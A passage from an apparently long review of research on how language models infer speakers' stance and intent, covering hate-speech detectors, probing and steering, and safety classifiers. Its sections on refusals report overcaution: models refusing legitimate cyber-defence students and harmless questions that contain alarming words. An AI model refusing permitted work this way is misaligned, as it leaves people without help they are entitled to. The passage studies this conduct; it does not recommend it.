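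The mistakes can be serious. In one post, Llama 3.3 translated a term for suicide as forming romantic relationships and a reference to mass murder as extreme emotional distress. A reader who relied on that translation would miss both references and see only sadness about dating. The error was more in the meaning of the words than in the speaker's tone. De Kock and colleagues suggest that developers contribute to such errors when they remove toxic text from training data.

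Knowing the vocabulary isn't enough to determine a speaker's stance, because members of these forums also use their terms to discuss exercise and other harmless subjects. A word may show that a speaker belongs to a group without showing what the speaker thinks of a particular target. Training on forum posts can still help in other ways. De Kock and colleagues gave a small classifier further training on posts from the misogynist forum, then tested it on texts that mostly reflected jihadist and far-right views. Its macro-F1 for judging how radical the texts were rose from 56.9 to 62.1. This gain can't come only from knowing jihadist and far-right terms.

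Some Chinese-speaking reviewers on Google Maps also disguise complaints so that business owners and translation software will miss them. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) named their paper, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, after one such disguise, a Chinese phrase that sounds like "not tasty" when said quickly. They assembled 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language. Coded language is rare in practice; they found only 19 examples in one set of 5,391 restaurant reviews.

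DeepSeek-V3.2 was best at spotting coded reviews, with an F1 of 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5 mini at 0.74. Two small open models scored 0.56 and 0.46. Coded language does not always hide an attack, since the most frequent example is a playful spelling of a common grammatical word and others disguise praise.

In a second task, which is closer to stance detection, the models predicted how many stars the reviewer had given, so the gold label came from the writer instead of an annotator. The table shows the mean squared error, which would be 1 if a model missed every rating by exactly one star. Wan and colleagues tested the coded reviews as written, with a placeholder replacing each coded expression, and with each expression decoded.

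| Model | Ordinary reviews | Coded, as written | Code replaced by placeholder | Code deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |

Llama and Qwen did better when the coded expressions were removed, so the surface meaning was misleading them. DeepSeek did much worse without the expressions and gained nothing from having them deciphered, so it must already have understood many of them. Removing the expressions made little difference to GPT-5 mini, but deciphering them helped. In these coded reviews, deciphering the expressions removed much of the error for the models that had not understood them.

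Some hostile messages contain no special vocabulary. Sabadin and colleagues give the invented example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise could send to a 13-year-old. Only the relationship between the two people and the rest of the conversation distinguish the cases, so a dictionary would not help. The researchers know of no public dataset of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

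### False alarms and misses in the same system

A system can avoid false alarms by missing more hate, or the reverse, so it is best to measure both errors together. Sabadin and colleagues measured both for five systems, using two groups of HateCheck texts. The first group, harmless look-alikes, includes counter-speech, negated hate, reclaimed slurs and friendly swearing. The second, implicit hate, consists of hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

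The table shows the English results. The last column is the AUC, the probability that a system rates a random example of implicit hate as more harmful than a random look-alike. Guessing would give 0.5.

| System | Look-alikes flagged (percent) | Implicit hate missed (percent) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7 | 60.7 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 | 15.0 | 0.73 |
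| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 |

(The word list gives no scores, so its figure is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups.)

Individual annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the same texts, but HateCheck includes only texts on which most annotators agreed. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems rely largely on surface form, though their figures seem to support a more favorable view of the larger guard models. Many of the harmless texts contain offensive words and the hateful ones don't, so a system that relied on word polarity alone should score below 0.5, as the word list does. An AUC of 0.87 requires some understanding of what a text says about its target.

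PolyGuard separates the two groups slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard but flags more than twice as many look-alikes. Much of its over-flagging must therefore come from a low threshold. An operator can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more hate. Changing the threshold can't help when a system gives similar scores to a slur and to someone's objection to it.

In Arabic, the two larger guard models had an AUC of only 0.59, while native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.86. PolyGuard flagged 69 percent of the Arabic look-alikes and missed 16 percent of the implicit hate. Both figures are worse than its English ones, so Arabic speakers would be falsely accused more often and protected less. In Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 20 percent of the look-alikes but missed 77 percent of the hate, so its false-alarm rate alone would overstate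 how well it treated Hindi speakers.

All three authors are affiliated with a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behavior, so they have an interest in showing that current tools rely on wording. They disclose this, and they tested none of the company's products.

### Ignorance of a community and misreading of a speaker

| Error | Where the deciding information is | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
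| Flagging a reply that quotes a false claim and corrects it | in the text | misreading the speaker |
| Flagging a reclaimed slur by an unknown author | outside the text | missing knowledge of the speaker |
| Flagging the same slur after learning that the author is in-group | in the prompt | misreading the speaker |
| Treating a dialect or mock insults as abuse | in a community's habits of speech | missing knowledge of the community |
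| Missing the meaning of a forum's private term | in the community's other posts | missing knowledge of the community |
| Taking a disguised complaint at face value | in the sound or shape of the words | missing knowledge of the code |

The causes call for different remedies. A glossary or some example posts can help a model with private terms, and evidently did on the two forums, but neither would help a model that flags a reply after reading the words "is inaccurate". That model needs a rule about quotation, or better training in applying one.

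Missing knowledge of the author is the hardest to remedy, because an overseer often can't obtain it and a model that guesses may rely on stereotypes. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a competition on reclaimed LGBTQ language in English, Spanish and Italian that lets researchers measure how much this knowledge matters. In one track, systems see only the tweet, and in the other they can also use the author's profile description. Errors that disappear in the second track probably came from not knowing who the author was. If an error remains even though the profile shows who the author is, the system probably misread the author.

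## What models represent internally about a speaker's purpose

When a model misjudges a speaker, it may have failed to infer what the speaker wanted, or it may have inferred this but not used it in its reply. The answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose internal calculations anyone can record. So far they have mostly looked for speaker intent, such as whether someone wants praise or criticism, rather than stance toward a target.

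### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. As Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers first train the language model, then freeze it and train the probe on its hidden states. They test the probe on texts they held back from the probe's training.

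For a property with two values, such as wanting praise or criticism, a common kind of probe calculates

P(criticism | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is the hidden state and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. The weights also define a direction: moving a hidden state along it makes the probe more confident that the speaker wants criticism.

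An accurate probe may have learned only vocabulary. If everyone who wants criticism mentions "flaws", a probe can identify them by detecting that word. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on requests from the same datasets as their training examples, but classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95 percent.

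Sentence patterns can mislead a probe too. When Wang and colleagues changed harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, such as "How to make a bread", the probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of them correctly. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. Researchers can catch such shortcuts by training a probe on some phrasings and testing it on others.

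Another check uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes again. A probe can succeed at this second task only by memorizing. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

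selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The complex probe could learn almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, a probe with low selectivity may have relied on irrelevant features.

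Belinkov points out that this method suits properties of single words better than properties of sentences. For whole messages, researchers can shuffle the labels among the messages and retrain the probe several times. The resulting scores show what accuracy to expect by chance.

### Praise or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used all three checks in July 2026. In each message in the study, someone shares something they made. One version opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." Another opens with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

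Kwon wrote eight openings for a speaker who wants recognition and eight for a speaker who wants a critique, then combined them with 60 objects to make 120 messages. Kwon trained a probe to classify the speaker's purpose from the model's hidden state just before it replies. The training messages used seven pairs of openings, and the test messages used the eighth.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was at most 0.61 at these layers. A word-count classifier scored 0.48, no better than guessing. Kwon also ran a deliberately flawed version of the test without held-out phrasings, and the probe already scored 1.00 at layer 6.

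In other experiments, either both openings made a request or the speaker only implied a purpose. For example, "it's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the speaker wants appreciation, while "it's going in my portfolio" suggests that they want scrutiny. The table shows accuracy on these and other contrasts.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Models | Word count | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
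| Recognition or critique, stated | 6 | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| Recognition or critique, both phrased as requests | 4 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Recognition or critique, implied | 6 | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Venting or wanting a solution, stated | 2 | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Wanting support or wanting help, implied | 6 | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

The six main models come from four families and have at most 14 billion parameters each. A seventh, Qwen2.5-32B, gave similar results for recognition and critique. The probe also scored 0.99 on two models before their instruction training, so those models had learned the distinction from ordinary text.

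The identical endings are a weaker control than they seem, because a hidden state at the end of a message contains information from the whole message, including the opening. Most of the protection against vocabulary effects comes from the held-out phrasings, and there were only eight pairs. The word-count classifier is also a weak baseline, because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated words. The probe could benefit from their similarity in meaning without any inference about the speaker. A stronger baseline, which Belinkov lists among the usual comparisons, would use word vectors that represent each word's general meaning but not its context.

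### Purpose or warmth

The implied messages about a birthday present sound warmer than those about a portfolio. A probe that detected only warmth could therefore appear to detect purpose, just as a stance classifier can score well by relying on sentiment.

To test this, Kwon varied warmth and purpose separately, so that some warm messages implied a wish for critique and some neutral ones implied a wish for recognition. An invented example of a warm message that implies a wish for critique is "It's for my mom's birthday and it has to be perfect." Kwon trained the probe on warm messages, then tested whether it could identify the purpose of neutral ones. If it had learned only warmth, it should have scored about 0.50.

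The probe scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B, which is good evidence that it detected something besides warmth. Its score of 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker evidence. Kwon also reports that the directions for purpose and warmth were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 to 0.16 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). But unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular when hidden states have thousands of numbers, so this result mainly rules out a strong overlap.

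### Replies that ignore the purpose

Although the probe identified the speaker's purpose perfectly, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong kind of reply. When speakers wanted recognition, it gave recognition 65 percent of the time and unrequested feedback the rest of the time.

Kwon then shifted the model's activations toward recognition while it was writing. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state:

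h′ = h + c · m · w/‖w‖

Here *m* is the average size of the hidden states at that layer, *w*/‖*w*‖ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and *c* sets the strength of the shift. The direction's sign is chosen so that the shift is toward recognition. The model respected the wish 82 percent of the time with *c* at 0.5 and 98 percent of the time with *c* at 1. With *c* at 1.5, its replies became incoherent.

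| Model | Respected the wish for recognition (percent) | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

Kwon says the first three models show the failure. The other three usually respected the wish without steering, which left little to improve. These scores depend on a list of feedback phrases, but the resulting labels mostly agreed with those of three human raters on 60 of Qwen2.5-3B's replies (kappa = 0.74). An unrequested tip is not always a mistake, and Kwon doesn't claim otherwise.

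Like steering, an explicit instruction about what the speaker wanted helped, raising Qwen2.5-3B's figure to 93 percent. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent.

Steering also reduced feedback to people who did want criticism. The share of replies to them that offered feedback fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68 to 42 percent on Llama. Steering may have made the models treat every speaker as wanting recognition, or it may just have suppressed feedback. Kwon favors the first explanation because the steering direction differed from one fitted to the presence of feedback in the replies, but that second direction was a noisy estimate.

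Random shifts of the same size served as a further control. On 24 messages, steering Qwen2.5-3B toward critique produced 14 more replies with feedback than steering it toward recognition. None of 48 random directions had as large an effect, though one produced a difference of 13. For the contrast between support and help, random directions worked about as well as the learned one. The probe could find the purpose in that case, but steering gave no evidence that the models' replies depended on it.

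*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) similarly warns that its probes for what a model assumes about its user may have captured features of wording that go along with those assumptions. Steering with the probes still reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A property can also be decodable without affecting a model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples that all had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states. The same problem arises in safety tests when a model's behavior changes even though it has recovered the user's intent.

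In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the model at 67 percent. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 percent. Kwon suggests that the model represents the purpose several layers before using it to choose a reply, but acknowledges that the same order may occur for information a model uses normally. Asking the model directly what the speaker wants would be a useful comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with models' answers for a different property, the outside capabilities that a request calls for.

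### Rhetorical questions in two datasets

A probe that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with much larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, each labeled as rhetorical or as a real request for information.

Within each dataset, the better probes separated rhetorical from genuine questions with an AUC of about 0.80 to 0.90 (guessing would give 0.5). When Yao and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, the AUC was still about 0.7 to 0.8, so some of what the probes had learned carried over.

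But probes from the two datasets differed in which questions they ranked as most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues measured the overlap between the two probes' top 20 percent lists with the Jaccard index, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was often below 0.2. For the 484 Reddit test questions, each list has about 97 entries, so an index of 0.2 means that the lists share about 32, compared with about 19 for two random lists.

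Some of this disagreement comes from the type of probe. Within one dataset, a probe that used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states had a top-list overlap of only about 0.25 with probes trained as classifiers. The directions from the two datasets were also far from parallel, with cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4.

The Reddit passages that each probe ranked highest suggest what it had learned. The Reddit probe favored long arguments organized around rhetorical questions, such as an attack on human vanity that includes the line "Who but us cares?" The Twitter probe favored brief exclamations such as "Wait, what?" Its second-ranked passage was a comment about a dispute over visitation rights, with questions that had the form of a challenge but were requests for information according to the gold label.

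Yao and colleagues conclude that these models represent rhetorical questions along several directions, so it is risky to call any single direction the model's representation of what a speaker means. The labels also leave out the speaker's stance. "Who would ever agree with this?" and "Who could possibly object?" are both rhetorical, but the first opposes a proposal and the second supports one.

### How much a model's output depends on intent

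Researchers can also measure the influence of intent without opening the model. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, ask why a model's answers differ. They separate the variation into a part due to what users want to know, a part due to how they phrase it, and a part that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

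Here *v* is the model's numerical answer, *I* is the intent, and *p* is the exact prompt. E is the average and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing each part by the total variance gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose some users ask how many minutes an 8-kilometer bicycle ride will take, and others ask about a 14-kilometer ride. The model sees two phrasings of each question and answers each twice.

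| Ride | Phrasing | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | first | 16, 32 | 24 |
| 8 km | second | 28, 44 | 36 |
| 14 km | first | 36, 52 | 44 |
| 14 km | second | 48, 64 | 56 |

The means for the two rides are 30 and 50, each 10 from the overall mean of 40, so intent contributes 10² = 100. Each phrasing's mean is 6 from the mean for its ride, so phrasing contributes 6² = 36. Each answer is 8 from the mean for its phrasing, so chance contributes 8² = 64. The total variance is 200, of which intent accounts for 50 percent, phrasing for 18 percent and chance for 32 percent.

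Kunievsky and Evans applied this to 24 estimation tasks about subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents and 10 phrasings. They produced the phrasings by translating the questions through several languages and back into English. They collected about 1.77 million answers from five Llama and Gemma models. One human annotator judged that 95 percent of a sample of the paraphrases preserved the intent, and a second judged that 91 percent did.

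Intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50 percent in answers from the three larger ones. The small models' answers varied mostly by chance. When Llama 3B estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, chance accounted for 93 percent of the variation. When Llama 70B estimated how long people wait for various things, intent accounted for 76 percent.

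The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. In one case, about the hours a city department spends coordinating events, phrasing accounted for 69 percent of the variation. A model that responds more to a prompt can therefore also respond more to irrelevant wording.

"Intent" has a narrow meaning in these experiments, since the user usually states exactly what they want to know. A model can distinguish 8 kilometers from 14 by reading the number, without inferring an unstated purpose. The shares of variance also depend on how different the chosen intents are. If the second ride in the example were 40 kilometers, intent would account for a larger share even if the model were no better at understanding people. Comparisons between models are safer because all five answered the same questions.

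To adapt the method to stance, a researcher could replace the intents with different stances, express each one in both positive and negative words, and have a model label it. Since "favor", "against" and "neutral" are not numbers, the calculation would use entropy, a measure of unpredictability, instead of variance. Kunievsky and Evans provide the entropy version and demonstrate it with loan decisions. A large phrasing share would show that a model's stance labels depend on how the speaker expresses a position.

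### Training a model to separate the two

Someone can complain about work by posting a meme that pairs a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday." In *Beyond the Literal*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models to separate such a post's literal content from its intended meaning, using a system called Intent Projection.

The system first combines summaries of the image and the caption into one list of numbers, *c*. It then removes from *c* the directions that represent the image alone and the caption alone. If those directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and *c* were (3, 2, 1), the result would be (0, 0, 1). The remainder is meant to represent what only the combination conveys. The system also labels the post's apparent and real feelings separately, so the Monday meme would be labeled positive for apparent feeling and negative for real feeling.

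The model then writes a literal description, an explanation of why the author combined the image and text, and a statement of the author's intent. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the final statement resembles a reference answer and penalizes it when the statement resembles its own literal description:

reward = similarity to the reference − λ · similarity to the literal description + smaller rewards

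The smaller rewards are for the correct feeling label and format. The penalty strength, λ, worked best between 0.3 and 0.7; a stronger penalty made the model avoid literal content even when it was part of what the author meant.

On a test of explaining why people posted memes on Reddit, this training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 16.0 to 32.8. Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.9 without special training. The scores are from ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the sequence of words matches a reference answer, so a correct explanation in different words can score low. On a sarcasm detection test, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 74.8 to 83.7 percent.

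Zhao and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The last column covers the one-third of posts whose intended meaning differed most from their literal content.

| Version | All posts | Largest difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Without removing the literal directions | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| Without the feeling labels | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| Without the penalty for literal answers | 29.5 | 23.8 |
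| Without reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 19.9 |
| Without the three-part answer | 24.2 | 17.6 |

Removing the literal directions was the only step that directly changed the internal representation, and it helped less than the structured answer and the penalty. The model still receives the full image and caption, so this step doesn't remove the literal content from the model. The results show that training can make a model better at explaining intended meaning, but they don't show that its hidden states separate literal from intended content.

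### From purpose to stance

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, come closer to stance toward a target, but they studied the models' own positions on political statements. They rewrote the statements in six ways, some keeping the meaning and others reversing it. Four open models gave unstable responses under both kinds of rewriting.

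Huang and colleagues looked for where the changes arose by copying activations from a model's processing of the original statement into its processing of the rewritten one. If this restores the original response, the copied activations probably carry information that affects it. Copying had the strongest effects in middle-to-late layers at the last position in the prompt. This method tests whether activations influence the output, which a probe does not. However, the study examined the model's own opinion of a statement, not its judgment of what a speaker thinks.

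A direct test of speaker stance could borrow Kwon's design. A researcher would give the model the same text after different targets. For example, the tweet about pregnant women's rights could follow either "legalization of abortion" or "pro-life movement." A probe would predict the speaker's stance from the hidden state at the end of the text. The researcher would test the probe on targets and wordings absent from its training, so that it couldn't rely on memorizing which targets people usually support. Copying activations between the two versions would then show whether the model's stance label depended on the information the probe had found.

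## Judging harmful intent in conversations

An overseer that reads conversations for signs of harm has to judge a speaker's intent as well as their stance, often from messages in which nobody states either.

### Four inferences

The overseer has to work out whose words a message contains, whether the speaker endorses them, who any hostility is aimed at, and whether the speaker intends to act. The messages below are all invented and harmless.

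| Message | What the overseer must infer | Result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "He texted me 'I'm going to kill you.' Should I call the police?" | Whose words are they? | The victim appears to have made the threat |
| "In chapter nine, my narrator says the judge deserved the poison. Is she convincing?" | Does the speaker endorse them? | A novelist appears to approve of murder |
| "I'm sick of the people who keep threatening our mosque" | Toward whom does the hostility run? | A worshipper appears to hate the mosque |
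| "I'm going to murder my brother. He ate my birthday cake" | Does the speaker mean to act? | A joke appears to be a threat |
| "Dad gets home at seven. We'll turn off the lights and wait behind the door" | Does the speaker mean to act? | A surprise party appears to be an ambush |

The last message, like the one about the woman who takes the side door, could also come from someone planning a real attack.

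The first two errors are failures to distinguish use from mention, and the third is a stance reversal. The fourth inference goes beyond stance detection. If an overseer gets each of the four inferences right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 81 percent of the time.

### Refusals that follow vocabulary

A chatbot makes a similar judgment when it decides whether to help with a request, so its refusals can show what it treats as a sign of harmful intent. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in this contest defend live computer systems against professional attackers who are part of the event, so every request was legitimate.

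The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Replies that gave only vague advice counted as refusals. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained security terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2 percent of the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5 percent), followed by GPT-4o (10.2 percent) and Llama 3.3 (6.6 percent).

Campbell and colleagues call the two groups of requests semantically equivalent, but they formed the groups with a keyword search, not by rewording the same requests. Requests that mention a payload are probably more often about malware. The models refused 34.3 percent of malware-analysis requests but no log-analysis requests, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the task.

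The published percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed term, and that these requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. The other refusals, roughly seven in eight, were of requests with none of the terms. Campbell and colleagues found that a classifier could predict refusals fairly well (AUC 0.83) from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. The AUC was 0.57 when the classifier used only the listed terms and any claims of authorization. They conclude that the models react more to a request's general resemblance to harmful content than to single words.

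Students who said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8 percent against 11.6). When the researchers rewrote such requests without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence than the keyword comparison because the tasks stayed the same. A model can't verify the claim, and dishonest users can make it too, but it should at least not count against an honest user. The paper also reports a 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both a security term and a claim of authorization, but this figure appears to come from only about ten requests.

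A September 2026 experiment shows how training can tie refusals to a word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) noticed that the replies used in safety training usually combine a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with or without the stock refusal in the replies.

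Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on both parts, but gave instructions after training on explanations alone. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, it answered 39 percent of the questions after training on both parts and 71 percent after training on explanations alone. The loss in safety was small. The model's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.

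To test single words, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen keyword. They trained one model this way for each of five keywords, then asked each model 50 harmless questions about every keyword. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered.

| Keyword in the question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to this keyword | Stock refusals tied to another keyword |
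|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

For every keyword, the model trained to refuse on that word answered the fewest questions. Some differences are only a few questions, and most of the drop for "money" occurred no matter which keyword the model was trained to refuse on. But the models differed only in which training replies opened with a refusal, so the experiment shows cause and effect, which the competition data can't show.

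The wording of the stock phrase mattered little. When Kim and Kim opened every safety reply with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model still answered only 44 percent of the XSTest-Safe prompts. Any fixed opening seems to lead a model to attend to surface features of the request.

There is less evidence of this problem in more recent models. In October 2026, *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported one false refusal in 2,000 replies to harmless requests from 25 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. However, the study used only 80 requests, and the published examples are plainly innocent, such as how to evaluate access permissions for an authorized audit. These requests are an easier test than a question about shooting a good photo. The study also left out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models.

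### The same intent in two wordings

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, RiskCueBench, to separate a model's understanding of a request from its decision whether to help. It has 120 risky aims in categories such as identity deception and sabotage. Each aim appears in four wordings: abstract or specific, and with or without an explicit mention of risk. The test has two steps:

1. **Recovering the intent.** The model reads the request and states the action, object, goal, context and expected form of answer. Its statement gets a score from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or more counts as recovering the intent.
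2. **Replying.** In a separate run, the model answers the same request as it would for an ordinary user. Graders record whether it refused and whether its reply advanced the risky aim.

The main comparison is between abstract and specific wordings that don't mention risk. It uses only the 2,335 of 3,000 pairs in which a model recovered the intent from both wordings. With the specific wording, refusals were 17.5 percentage points less common, and replies that advanced the risky aim were 10.7 points more common. An overall safety score, from 0 to 4, was 0.44 points lower.

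These results suggest that a model can identify what a request is for and still reply based on its wording, much as Kwon's models did not act on a purpose that a probe could detect. However, adding an explicit mention of risk did not make models refuse more, which conflicts with a simple keyword explanation. Refusals fell by an estimated 9.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Language models assigned the grades, and human raters checked 400 of them. The grades agreed weakly with the human consensus on the overall safety score (kappa = 0.27) and moderately on refusals (0.57) and unsafe help (0.53). The 17.5-point drop in refusals is therefore more trustworthy than the change in the safety score. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the 766 pairs with full marks for intent, the drop shrank to 6.4 points and could have been due to chance. Part of the main result may come from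 cases where the tested models interpreted the request only roughly.

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues kept the requests abstract so they could be published safely. In one example, the model has to evaluate whether a request for restricted records should be treated as risky. Answering would not help anyone steal records, so refusing would be the worse reply. If this example is typical, some of the drop in refusals is an improvement.

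The average also hides large differences among model families. With specific wording, refusals fell by 70 points for Gemma and 28 for Qwen, but by only 6 or 7 for Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. They hardly changed for Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. (A model that almost never refuses would also show no change.)

### Teaching a classifier to state the intent

If a classifier can identify an intent but then fails to use it, one remedy is to make it write down the intent and reward it for doing so correctly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (June 2026) tried this in *Paved with True Intents* with safety classifiers, which sort requests into harmful and harmless.

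Ferrao and colleagues began with an existing collection of labeled requests and kept the 1,275 for which an earlier set of classifiers had estimated the probability of harm at between 0.35 and 0.65. For each request, annotators wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, with "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" as the middle points. After the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, annotators agreed moderately with one another (kappa = 0.55), and their labels matched the original ones for 72 percent of the requests.

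The researchers used these intents in four kinds of training. The table shows the average F1 for detecting harmful requests across five outside tests.

| Model | Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | imitating the human intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | also learning to prefer them to plausible errors | 0.812 |
| Gemma-3-12B | imitating a larger model's reasoning, built around the human intents | 0.822 |
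| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards for correct labels | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards for correct labels and faithful intents | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.782 |

In the version with the highest score, the model tries several answers to each request, and each answer earns

reward = format × label × length × intent

The label factor is zero if the label is wrong, so a response with the wrong label gets no credit even if it describes the intent well. A response with the correct label gets less credit if another model judges that the stated intent misrepresents the user's goal. That model agreed with a human expert in 74 percent of sampled cases.

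The fairest measure of this last factor compares two models that both had to state an intent, only one of which was rewarded for stating it faithfully. The rewarded model scored 0.836, and the other scored 0.818. Most of the gain came from two tests. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958, so the reward helped where vocabulary is most misleading. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, F1 rose from 0.685 to 0.743. It fell slightly on two of the other tests.

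The other gains are less certain. The score of 0.812 comes from a selected run, but the average over ten runs was 0.795, barely better than plain imitation. Ferrao and colleagues also did not try rewards without a stated intent, so their design can't show how much stating the intent contributes by itself.

Having a model write down the user's intent makes its errors easier to diagnose. On one test, the imitation model's errors were mostly harmful requests that it labeled safe, often after it accepted an innocent framing as the user's real goal. On the chatbot conversations, it also raised many false alarms. The reward-trained model corrected 71 of these, and in six of the 71 the two models had described the user's intent in nearly the same words. In those six cases, the imitation model had evidently identified the intent correctly but flagged the request anyway. Tying the verdict more closely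 to the stated intent might fix this kind of error, whereas better training in identifying intent would not.

### Why false alarms outnumber real cases

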